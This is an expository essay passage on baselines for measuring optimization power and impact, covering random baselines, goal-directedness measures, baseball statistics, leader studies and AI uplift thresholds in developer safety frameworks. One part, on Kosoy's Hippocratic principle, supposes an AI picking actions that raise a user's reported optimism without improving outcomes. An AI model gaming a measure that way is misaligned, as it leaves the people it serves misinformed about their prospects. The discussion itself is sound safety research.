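The analyst still has to decide which cases to average over. Over a whole winter, six plants might survive on one night in eight with the controller idle, but never on a night as cold as this one. If the analyst averages over only nights this cold, the controller's score is infinite again.

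## Comparing with random behaviour

A random baseline replaces the system's choices with random ones, while everything else follows its usual rules. Suppose a greenhouse controller has four possible actions, which would save 8, 6, 2 and 0 plants. If it picked among them with equal odds, it would save (8 + 6 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 4 plants on average. The real controller saved 6, so its measured effect is +2 plants. Its score in bits is log2(4/2) = 1, because two of the four actions save at least 6 plants.

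Comparing a system with random behaviour tests how likely it is that the system did so well by accident. If a stranger enters the right four-digit code at the first attempt, either they knew it or they made a guess that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Calculating that chance requires only a list of the possible codes, so nobody has to imagine a world without the stranger or decide what doing nothing at a keypad would mean. Random behaviour also produces a range of outcomes, so scores in bits are usually finite, whereas saving even three plants gave an infinite score against an idle controller.

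*Measuring Optimization Power* treats a result that chance would rarely match as strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter objects that this repeats a common mistake with p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter would instead compare how probable the exact result is with and without an optimizer, which requires a model of how an optimizer would behave as well as a model of chance.

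### Four kinds of randomness

Suppose a corridor has ten junctions, and the left-hand path at each one is a dead end, so a walker gets out only by turning right ten times in a row. The number of bits a successful walker scores depends on what the baseline randomises.

The simplest method gives every outcome equal weight, as Yudkowsky does when he counts states. The walk can end at the exit or in any of ten dead ends, so the exit has probability 1/11 and reaching it scores 3.5 bits. If the analyst distinguishes only between getting out and failing to, the score falls to 1 bit. Neither figure depends on what the walker can do. Counting physical states gives stranger results. Somebody who makes ice by putting a glass of water in the freezer would score an enormous number of bits, because frozen arrangements are a tiny share of all the possible arrangements of the molecules.

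Alternatively, each turn can be chosen at random separately. A walker who tosses a coin at every junction gets out once in 1,024 tries on average, which corresponds to 10 bits.

A whole policy can also be chosen at random, which the walker then follows to the end. Yudkowsky similarly suggests asking how improbably good a plan is among all possible plans. The score depends on which policies can be drawn. If the walker can't tell the junctions apart, the only fixed policies are "always left" and "always right", so one of the two succeeds and the score is 1 bit. If the walker can tell them apart, there are 1,024 policies, only one of which gets out, and the score is 10 bits again.

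Random steps can also give a lower score than random fixed policies. Suppose there is only one junction, where a right turn leads out and a left turn leads back to the junction, and the walker has ten tries. A walker who tosses a coin at each try gets out with probability 1,023/1,024, so success scores close to 0 bits against random steps. Half the fixed policies turn left every time and never get out, so success scores 1 bit against a randomly chosen fixed policy.

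Finally, a computer program can be chosen at random, with each additional bit of length making a program half as likely. If "always turn right" takes 3 bits in some language, it has probability 1/8 and the walker scores about 3 bits. Unlike random steps, this method gives a higher score for a corridor of the same length whose correct turns follow no pattern, because a program for that corridor has to list the turns.

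| What chance chooses | Bits if every correct turn is right | Bits if the turns have no pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The place where the walk ends | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Each turn | 10 | 10 |
| A policy with a separate turn for each junction | 10 | 10 |
| "Always left" or "always right" | 1 | infinite |
| A program, with short ones likelier | about 3 | 10 or more |

The best baseline depends on the kind of accident the analyst wants to rule out. A wind-up toy with a bent axle might turn right at every junction, and it would score 10 bits against random steps. Yudkowsky points out that we don't need to say a coin wants to land heads if "it always lands heads" describes it just as well. Similarly, we don't need to say the toy wants to turn right. A baseline of fixed policies or short programs makes such regular behaviour fairly likely, so the toy scores lower against it.

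### Goals that are simpler than the behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has built a measure of goal-directedness on random programs. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, give it in this form:

g(π) = max over u and M of [min K(π′) − K(u, M)]

Here π is the system's policy, u is a possible utility function and M is a description of the world. K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The minimum is over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π.

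The first term is the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal as well as the system does. A program of length K has a probability of about 2^−K, so this term is roughly Yudkowsky's bits with policies in place of outcomes. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the world. Without it, any system could be given a high score by defining its goal as doing exactly what it did. Describing such a goal takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour, so the subtraction brings the score to about zero. The score is high only if the goal has a short description and every program that achieves it as well as the system does is long.

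A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's overview of her research, suggests that the formula might give some very agentic programs a low score because optimization algorithms are simple. A program that tries every plan and picks the best needs a description of the goal, a description of the world and a few lines of code for the search. The formula subtracts the length of both descriptions, so only the search code can add to the score. Only a policy that no program can match gets an infinite score. An example is AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run.

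Kosoy has also worked out a version that counts computing time and memory as well as program length. Time is counted logarithmically, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the total as writing n bits into the program. A short program that needs an enormous search therefore no longer has a low total.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define an agent's intelligence relative to a "baseline policy mixture", a set of policies with a probability attached to each. They suggest giving simpler policies higher probabilities.

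### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues supply the model of an optimizer needed to answer the p-value objection. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

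The calculation starts with a utility function and a list of the system's decisions. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, one finds the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. Entropy measures randomness and is highest when all options are equally likely. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. This produces one model policy for each level of competence, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

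For a single decision, the model policies have this form:

P(d given s) = exp(β × E[U given d and s]) / (the sum of the same expression over all options)

Here d is an option, s is what the system observes and U is the utility. The rationality parameter β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 all options are equally likely. As β grows, the policy picks the best option more reliably, and if β is negative it favours bad ones.

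One then picks the model policy that best predicts the system's real choices. With natural logarithms, and n for the number of options at each decision,

MEG = max over model policies of E[sum over decisions of (log P(the system's choice) − log(1/n))]

The term log(1/n) is the score of a uniformly random policy. Without the subtraction, scores would depend heavily on the number of options. Random guessing gets −0.69 with two options and −1.39 with four, and subtracting log(1/n) sets both to zero. The subtraction also ensures that MEG is never negative, because the family includes the uniformly random policy, so the best model in the family predicts at least as well as that policy.

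Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best model has β = log 2 and assigns the same probability to moving towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

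MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A score of 0.19 means that each run typically multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by about 1.2, so 20 runs typically multiply them by nearly 50. MEG avoids the mistake with p-values because it compares the probability of the same behaviour under two hypotheses.

MEG is also a more sensible measure of random behaviour than an average of Yudkowsky's bits. A mouse that moves at random gets the cheese half the time. It scores 1 bit when it gets the cheese and 0 when it doesn't, so it averages 0.5 bits without optimizing anything. A mouse that gets the cheese 80 percent of the time averages 0.8 bits. Converted to bits, MEG is 0 for the random mouse and 0.28 for the other.

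Multiplying all the utilities by a constant doesn't change MEG, because MEG is calculated using the best value of β, and halving β cancels a doubling of the utilities. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would make a mouse that always reaches the cheese look more goal-directed, raising its log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018. A system that can't affect the utility scores 0. The bottle cap also scores 0 if its model gives it only one possible behaviour, because log 1 = 0.

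### Doing the worst thing

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a model with a large negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how likely a performance is to be an accident, and that always failing is no more likely to be an accident than always succeeding. They note that the score could be made negative when a system does worse than random, but they keep it unsigned for simplicity.

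In the greenhouse, a controller that always opens the vents scores 1.39, the same as one that always heats at the right hours. A controller that always heats all night scores 0.21, because the best-fitting model of a system trying to save plants predicts it poorly. That model assigns a probability of 49 percent to heating at the right hours and 31 percent to heating all night. A controller that always does nothing also scores 0.21, because the results of the four actions are symmetrical around the average of four plants under random behaviour.

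The unsigned score may be enough to tell whether a system responds to plants at all, but an owner deciding whether to trust the system with plants also needs to know the sign.

### Tests in a small grid

When a system makes many decisions in a row, MacDermott and colleagues first guess β, then work out the model policy for that value and compare its expected utility with the real system's. They raise β if the real system does better and lower it if it does worse, repeating this until the two utilities match. If they don't know the goal, they also search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

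The class of utility functions needs limits, because any system that behaves deterministically is perfectly goal-directed towards some utility function defined over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

MEG was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the agent up an extra square. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

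In the first experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time and otherwise acted optimally. Its MEG for the real reward was 2.4 when it acted randomly 10 percent of the time, 0.20 at 50 percent, and almost zero at 90 percent. When the algorithm could search for a utility function, the scores fell from 26.1 to 0.09 over the same range. At 10 percent, another utility function therefore predicted the agent's behaviour much better than the real reward did, so the utility function that fits best may not be the agent's goal.

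The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. An optimal agent's MEG for the real reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues say the score fell overall because doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when more policies do well. The small rise at four squares doesn't fit this explanation. When the algorithm searched for the goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better.

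These are small tests, and the method may take too much computation in large environments. It also requires running various policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour alone are not enough. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

### Drawing goals at random

Xu and Rivera's own measure looks at how often a policy would turn up if somebody drew goals at random. One of their procedures draws a policy uniformly from all possible ones, where a policy is a fixed action for each state. Another draws a random reward for each transition between states and takes a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for those rewards. The score is the ratio of two probabilities:

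G(π) = P(π under random rewards) / P(π under random policies)

With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. If one in 1,000 random reward functions leads to a particular policy, that policy scores about 1,049. A score of 1 is neutral, and a policy scores close to 0 if almost no reward functions lead to it.

Going through every reward function is impossible, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio indirectly. They mix equal numbers of policies from the two procedures and train a classifier to estimate the probability c that a policy came from random rewards. By Bayes' rule, G = c / (1 − c), so a policy with c = 0.9 scores 9. A third procedure assigns rewards to only some transitions. Xu and Rivera treat these sparse rewards as simpler goals, which should favour policies that look further ahead.

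They tried this on 10,000 small artificial worlds, with an optimal policy for half of them and a random policy for the other half. How often a policy stayed in the same state was the most useful clue. Optimal policies did this less and tended to pass through states with more ways onward. The method worked only in worlds with some structure. When the transition probabilities were random, optimal policies were hard to tell from random ones, because 10,000 reward functions gave a nearly uniform spread of optimal policies, in which even the most common turned up only one to three times.

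Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations could tell the two kinds of training apart, even in copies trained on a different set of maths problems. The test compared two ways of training a model and included no model that behaved at random, so the result doesn't show how far a language model's behaviour is from chance.

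Xu and Rivera consider random policies a very poor baseline for a highly coherent policy. The classifier separates coherent from random policies so easily that c is close to 1, where tiny errors matter a lot. A change from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises G from 999 to 9,999. Chess has the same problem, since a grandmaster and a weak club player would both almost always beat an opponent who moved at random. Xu and Rivera instead propose a series of baselines. One could compare policies for sparse rewards with policies for rewards everywhere, compare the latter with random policies, and multiply the two ratios.

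### The paralysed person

A commenter on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, a 2012 forum post, proposes replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. If an AI affects the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, every signal it could send gets equal probability. For a person, every combination of nerve signals that the brain could send down the spinal cord gets equal probability. The score is the expected utility of the system's actual output minus the average expected utility of all its possible outputs.

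The commenter wants to separate optimization from physical power. Being paralysed or imprisoned doesn't make a person less intelligent. If no signal from a paralysed person's brain would move their arm, raising it is not among their options, so the average doesn't include it.

The simple difference doesn't fully achieve this. Suppose a prisoner chooses between options worth 0 and 1, a free person chooses between options worth 0 and 100, and both choose the better one. The prisoner scores 0.5 and the free person 50. Another participant, AlexMennen, suggested dividing by the standard deviation of the options' expected utilities. Both then score 1. The greenhouse controller scores (6 − 4) / 3.16 = 0.63, a perfect controller scores 1.26, and one that opens the vents scores −1.26. Unlike MEG, this measure therefore distinguishes the best action from the worst. If every option leads to the same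 result, the score is 0/0, which is reasonable because the case gives no evidence either way.

Someone in the discussion objects that if brain damage causes the paralysis, the lost signals still count as options, and the person scores lower for not using them. The score therefore depends on where the damage is. The commenter who made the proposal accepts this as the point of separating optimization from power. This is another form of the boundary problem, because where the noise enters determines what belongs to the person and what to their surroundings.

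### Which options to list

The original poster doubts that every optimizer has a list of outputs, since forest fires, natural selection and car factories don't have obvious ones. The commenter replies that one can't define an optimizer without defining its output, and suggests a test for natural selection. The test compares the fitness of a real population, in which selection kept a few of the mutations that arose over some period, with the average fitness of imaginary populations that kept a random subset of those mutations. The commenter has no good way to include forest fires and thinks this is a good sign, since a concept that covered everything would be too broad. The original poster disagrees, because fires consistently turn forests into burnt ones.

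Even with a clear set of outputs, the score depends on how the analyst divides them up. Suppose the greenhouse has two vents, and the analyst counts opening the left one, the right one or both as three separate options, each of which kills all the plants. The random average drops from 4 plants to 16/6, or about 2.7. The controller's effect rises from +2 to +3.3 and its score rises from 1 bit to 1.6, although its behaviour is unchanged. MEG has the same weakness, since its maximum rises from log 4 to log 6.

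Comparing a system with random raw signals exaggerates its influence. If the controller had to spell out the command "heat", random letters would produce the word once in 456,976 tries, so the controller would score almost 19 bits just for spelling it. Counting options with the same consequences as one would help, but the analyst must then decide which consequences count as the same. The analyst could instead weight the options by how often the system chooses them, as some methods for crediting members of a team do.

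The original poster also thinks equal weights need a justification, since we usually know more about a system than how many options it has. The commenter replies that an agent making a decision treats all its options as open, and that it is unclear what half an option would be. This reply works fairly well for a list of real choices, but less well for letters or voltages, where engineers chose the units for other reasons.

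They also disagree about whether random behaviour is a fair zero point. Random control signals make a car jerk around and hit things, while a car with no capabilities stands still. The commenter thinks a car driven with zero intelligence is the same as a car with random controls, and expects most random output from a computer to do nothing. Both are right about their own examples. When engineers have already connected a system to powerful equipment, random behaviour can do a lot of damage, so the system scores highly against that baseline merely by avoiding disaster.

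### Knowing a system better

Critics of scores in bits also object, as with the tidying robot, that the better one knows a system, the less it seems to optimize. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter applies similar reasoning to checkers. Since a program can now play provably correct checkers from the standard starting position, playing checkers would seem to take no more optimization than water running downhill. Others reply that a problem can have a known solution and still require optimization to solve.

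The reply is the same as for the robot. MEG compares predictions based on the goal with chance, rather than with the best prediction available. Over many games of checkers, moves chosen by dice would match the program's moves just as often after programmers solved the game as before. Similarly, the mouse's MEG would not change if a neuroscientist learned to predict its every move from its brain.

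Better knowledge of a system does affect whether it is useful to describe it in terms of goals. Yudkowsky acknowledges that whether a system has a better description than that depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind might model human brains like the moving parts of a machine. An engineer who has seen the toy's bent axle can explain its right turns without a goal, but the toy still scores 10 bits against random steps.

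### Finding the default distribution

Another criticism is that the only hard part is finding the default distribution, and the rest is arithmetic. If every possible state of the world has equal weight, getting a taco counts for the same number of bits in Berkeley, where it is easy, as in a desert, where it is hard. To correct this, the probabilities have to reflect how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what we were trying to measure.

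Using random actions as the baseline answers part of this criticism, because the environment then determines how likely each action is to produce each outcome. A person who wandered at random would find a taco far more often in Berkeley. If one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco, counting possible worlds makes pressing the first look like a vastly greater feat, although both take one press. Compared with pressing one of the two at random, someone who chooses the button for the outcome they want scores 1 bit, whether they want the best world or only a taco.

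The analyst still has to choose a probability distribution for the random actions, and in the corridor example that choice determined whether the score was 1 bit or 10. The critics are right that a score means little unless the reader knows which distribution was used, and that scores from different tasks are hard to compare. But they overstate the problem for two systems that perform the same task and each produce a single outcome with certainty. The better outcome never scores fewer bits than the worse one under any default distribution, so the choice of distribution can change the gap between the systems but can't reverse their order.

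This guarantee does not hold when the outcomes vary. When all three outcomes were equally likely under the baseline, the gambler in the earlier example scored 0.79 bits and a steady system that always reached the middle outcome scored 0.58. If the baseline probabilities of the best, middle and worst outcomes are instead 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the gambler scores 0.66 bits and the steady system scores 1, so their ranking reverses.

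## Comparing with a default or typical agent

The typical-agent baseline replaces the system with another agent and leaves everything else unchanged. The substitute can be an average agent of the same kind, the agent people expected to see, or the one that would actually take over. In the greenhouse, the eight human keepers save (2 × 8 + 5 × 6 + 1 × 2) / 8 = 6 plants on average. The controller also saved six, so its measured effect is zero plants. Measured in bits, it scores 0.19, because seven of the eight keepers save at least six plants. A controller that heated at the right hours would score +2 plants and 2 bits.

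People usually compare someone with a typical agent when they ask whether that person made a difference. A patient who asks this about a surgeon wants to know whether another surgeon would have done as well, not how the operation would have gone if the surgeon had stood still or cut at random. The comparison also suits driving, where doing nothing can cause a crash. Compared with an ordinary licensed driver, a careful driver gets credit only for the extra care.

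But comparing an agent with a typical one assumes that someone else would have been in its place. Suppose a hiker finds an injured stranger on a remote path and calls for help. Most hikers would have done the same, so the rescuer had almost no effect compared with a typical hiker. But if nobody else was coming that day, the stranger would have died without the call. In that case the hiker saved a life, and the removal baseline measures that effect.

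### Average players and replacement players

An "ordinary" agent can be the average one in a role or the one available at short notice. The difference matters when baseball statisticians estimate how many games a player has won for a team.

The websites FanGraphs and Baseball-Reference publish a baseball statistic called wins above replacement, which compares a player with someone a team could sign quickly and cheaply, often from the minor leagues. They assume that a team made up entirely of such replacement players would win about 29 percent of its games, or 48 of the 162 in a major-league season. The average team wins 81, about 33 more. An average player with a regular place is worth about 2 wins a season when the baseline is a replacement player, and zero when the baseline is an average player.

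An average player scores zero wins above average, which would mislead a team deciding whether to keep him. Other teams already employ most of the average players, so the team would probably have to replace him with somebody worse. A slightly weaker regular might score −0.5 wins against the average and +1.5 against a likely replacement, so the team would do worse without him. Wins above average also can't distinguish an average player who plays all season from one who spends it injured, since both score zero.

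The replacement level is partly a convention. The two websites used different levels until they agreed on a common one in 2013, and raising or lowering the level changes every regular player's total.

The greenhouse owner also has to choose between the average keeper and the one who is available. If the better keepers all have jobs elsewhere, the only one free tonight may be the one who saves two plants. Compared with that keeper, the controller's effect is +4 plants instead of zero. The average keeper is the right baseline for comparing the controller's skill with human skill, but an owner who needs cover for the night should use the keeper who would come.

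### Leaders who die in office

National leaders always have successors, so their countries provide a natural test of the effect of replacing a leader. But the timing of these changes is rarely random. Voters tend to re-elect governments during booms, and coups are less common when growth is high. A change in growth after a new leader arrives could therefore have the same cause as the change of leader.

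Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this by looking at leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. In the 130 countries they covered, 105 leaders died in office between 1945 and 2000. They excluded 28 assassinations, since economic conditions might have motivated the killers, and had enough growth data for 57 of the remaining deaths.

For each death, they compared average growth in the T years before it with average growth in the T years after. In their model, the change across a death has the variance

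2σ² / T + 2θ²s²(1 − ρ)

Here σ² is the ordinary year-to-year variance of the country's growth, s is the standard deviation of leader quality, and θ is the effect of quality on growth. The correlation ρ measures how alike successive leaders are. If leaders don't matter, θ is zero and only the first term is left. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed more after leaders died than ordinary variation would explain.

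"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) found that economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats in office but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect seemed larger for those with fewer constraints on their power. The paper estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changes growth by 1.5 percentage points a year.

The result depends on the replacement through the factor (1 − ρ). If every successor were identical to the leader they replaced, ρ would be 1 and the second term would vanish, however much leaders mattered. The estimate of 1.5 points assumes that ρ is zero. If ρ were 0.5, the same data would imply an effect √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points. The result for democracies could therefore mean that democratic leaders have little power over growth, or that democracies choose successors who resemble the leaders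 they replace.

The method also gives little information about any particular leader. Suppose a country's growth has a standard deviation of 5 points a year, and the analyst compares average growth in the five years before and after a leader's death. Without any leader effect, the change has a variance of 2 × 25 / 5 = 10, or a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Adding an effect of the estimated size raises the variance to 14.5 and the standard deviation to 3.8. An analyst could detect that difference across many deaths, but after a single death even a jump of 3 points could easily be luck. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant.

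### What people expected

Another possible substitute is the behaviour people expected. In an online discussion between AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah about what makes people feel that someone has affected them, Krakovna thought it natural to compare what an agent did with what would have happened if it had done nothing at its latest step. Shah proposed comparing it instead with "what the human expected the agent to do".

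The two proposals agree in many cases. We don't usually expect a particular person to step on our foot or steal our wallet, so either act has an impact by both standards. Shah's counterexample was driving. If the baseline is doing nothing, we have to compare other drivers with drivers who pass out at the wheel. That would cause accidents everywhere and a huge traffic jam, so other drivers would constantly have an enormous impact on you by continuing to drive. If the baseline is what you expect them to do, their normal driving has roughly no impact, while a driver who passed out and caused an accident would have a lot.

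Krakovna agreed that her first version had problems, and replied that a driver could instead do nothing from the start and never leave the garage. She also pointed out that an expectation is itself a counterfactual, because somebody has to model what would have happened if things had gone as expected. Eliciting an expectation requires a lot of information from the person, who may not have just one. Krakovna said that even when someone's behaviour surprises her, part of her often thinks she should have predicted it.

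Shah answered that it is unclear when the inaction should begin. When engineers train an AI in separate episodes, the start of an episode is an obvious choice, but a human life has no equivalent. And if the baseline were that all other drivers had stayed in their garages, its roads would always be empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of being unable to drive at 120 miles an hour, which seems wrong. He accepted that his own baseline was a counterfactual, but argued that counterfactuals are hard, so there may be no natural baseline.

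Shah seems right about how people talk, and he claimed little more than that. He had no strong view on which baseline an AI's designers should use to prevent catastrophes, and he saw no clear way to turn an expectation into code.

Another problem with using expectations as a safety standard is that people get used to bad behaviour. If the passengers on a tram line expect a pickpocket to take a wallet every day, the daily theft has no impact by this measure. This problem is easy to miss because "expect" can mean either "predict" or "require". A parent can require a teenager to be home by ten while predicting midnight. A baseline that requires honest behaviour would count the thefts, but somebody would have to decide what people ought to do.

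A commenter on Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) noticed that the baseline sometimes describes what should happen and sometimes what shouldn't, such as the death of a pedestrian. Krakovna replied that the baseline is only meant to describe what happens by default, so that an AI isn't penalised for effects it didn't cause. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which designers of such penalties generally try to avoid.

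### Training a default policy

In the same discussion, Alex Turner, another researcher on impact penalties, suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it wherever the baseline would otherwise have the agent do nothing. Turner thought this might help capture what normally happens. The real agent would then improve on the dumber policy.

For a car, an engineer might train a simple policy on records of ordinary human driving. The baseline car would stay on the road, so the engineer could see whether the real agent spilled coffee that an ordinary driver wouldn't have. But the simple policy's faults would become part of the baseline. If the baseline car clipped a parked car's mirror once a week, the agent could do the same without any measured impact.

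Turner's brief comment doesn't specify how capable the policy should be. A policy too weak to handle an icy bend would reintroduce the crash it was meant to remove, while one as capable as the agent would make the agent's measured contribution almost zero.

### Handing the decision to a human

Vanessa Kosoy's proposals use the AI's own user as the default agent. The AI and the user share one set of controls, and at each step the AI either acts or hands the decision to the user. The baseline is the outcome when the AI always hands over the decision, so that the user makes every decision alone.

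One version measures how dangerous a learning AI is up to some future event, such as the arrival of a better AI. It compares two hypothetical histories. Until the event, the baseline policy is in control in the first history and the learning AI is in control in the second. After the event, both histories continue with the best policy by the user's standards. The danger is the expected utility of the first history minus that of the second. The measure includes the period after the event because an AI might do no immediate damage but destroy opportunities that a later, better AI could have used.

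Kosoy later proposed a "Hippocratic principle", which says that an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone. Formally, whatever time T we choose for measuring the outcome,

average over possible worlds of max(0, V(user alone) − V(AI in charge)) ≤ ε

Here V is the expected value at time T, as the user judges it, and ε is a small number. Taking the maximum with zero inside the average makes the rule strict, because a gain in one possible world can't compensate for a loss in another. Suppose the AI would improve the outcome by 10 in one world and worsen it by 2 in another, and the two worlds are equally likely. The average improvement is 4, but the left side of the formula is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, so the AI breaks the rule if ε is less than 1.

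An AI can satisfy the rule by always handing over the decision, but then it's useless. Kosoy outlines a better approach, in which the AI chooses among actions the user might plausibly take. For example, it could draw five actions from its model of the user and pick the one after which the user would report the best chance of success. It would do this for a short period, check the user's new report, and repeat.

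The AI might choose an action that improves the report without improving the prospects. A commenter's example is eating a cannabis brownie, which makes the user more hopeful and less competent. If the user would do this 1 percent of the time, an AI that picks the best of five of the user's options would do it at most 5 percent of the time. More generally, if the user's own policy leads to a corrupted report with probability p, and the AI picks from the best fraction φ of the user's options, the probability rises to at most p/φ. Staying close to the user's policy therefore limits both the risk and how much the AI can add.

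Another commenter worried that the AI could only pass through situations that the user recognises as good, whereas chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people think are bad. Kosoy expected such an AI to play much better than its user, though not as well as a program free to play any move. Accepting weaker performance seems reasonable when a mistake could be catastrophic.

The advantage of a human default over a trained one is that the AI can observe it by letting the user make some of the decisions. But the rule guarantees only that the AI will do no worse than the user, so a reckless AI can satisfy it if the user is also reckless.

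### What an attacker could already do

AI developers use this kind of baseline when they judge whether a model would help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They compare the model with the substitute an attacker would otherwise use. People in the field often call the difference "uplift".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model belongs in the lowest tier if it offers only a minimal advantage over search engines and other public information, or gives experts minor help. It reaches the next tier if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The baseline for that tier is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

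OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also uses 2021 as a comparison. One condition for tracking a type of risk closely is that the harm is "net new", meaning that without frontier AI, the same people couldn't cause it on the same scale or at the same cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra.

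Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold by comparing a model with a human expert. A model crosses this threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons, if it would let a well-funded team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

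Both companies also consider rival models. OpenAI says it might relax its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, because OpenAI's own safeguards would then do less to reduce the total risk. It would have to confirm the release rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

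Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It changed this commitment in 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, notes that earlier versions of the policy already let Anthropic revise key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones.

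Anthropic now allows what it calls marginal risk analysis, which takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If this analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

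A randomised trial can measure uplift directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI language models or a comparison group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted the same series of laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the series, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

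Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026. OpenAI's threshold concerns uplift over the tools of 2021, which the trial doesn't directly measure because its comparison group had the internet of 2025.

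### When the typical agent changes

The main weakness of this baseline is that the typical agent changes over time. The baseball websites set the replacement level each season relative to that season's players, so if every player improved by the same amount, nobody's wins above replacement would rise. This is harmless in baseball, where one team's win is another's loss, but an attack does just as much damage when every other attacker has also become more capable.

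Suppose an attack using the tools of some starting year succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Each new AI model then raises the success rate by 20 percent over the best existing model, and developers allow any release that raises it by less than 25 percent. Every release passes, but after ten of them the success rate is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as high as at the start.

Two companies can get a similar result even if they release their models at the same time. Each may argue that its model adds little because the other's is available, though the risk would fall if both held back. This is why the word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition matters. A company can reasonably treat a rival's model as part of the background if it can't affect whether people can get that model. The argument is much weaker if the rival is releasing its model only because it expects the company to do the same.

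Baselines that start from the present state of the world can also drift. Marklund and colleagues compare an agent with what would have happened from the moment it became available. If developers applied this definition separately to ten agents in a row, and each removed 5 percent of the remaining advantage, each would score as one-twentieth of a catastrophe, but only about 60 percent of the original advantage would be left.

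Drift in the baseline can also make a system look better. If keepers lose their skills because controllers do the work, a typical keeper in ten years may save only four plants on a frosty night. A controller that still saves six would then score +2 instead of zero, without having improved. Kosoy's rule would also become easier to satisfy if users got worse at managing alone.

Fixing a reference year stops the baseline from drifting. In the example with ten releases, the second release would already show an increase of 44 percent over the starting year, and developers would have to stop or add safeguards. The years in the companies' frameworks work this way, whereas a baseline of search engines or public information shifts as those improve. The choice of year still matters, because help that the best models of 2023 could already give counts as uplift over the tools of 2021 but not over those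 models.

A baseline fixed to a past year, such as 2021, becomes harder to use as time passes. Researchers can deny a comparison group access to AI models, but they can't recruit people who have never learned anything from one, and they can't easily restore the internet of 2021. They also have to separate the effects of AI from those of other progress. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2021, both groups should have the cheaper equipment, or researchers will wrongly attribute the savings to AI.

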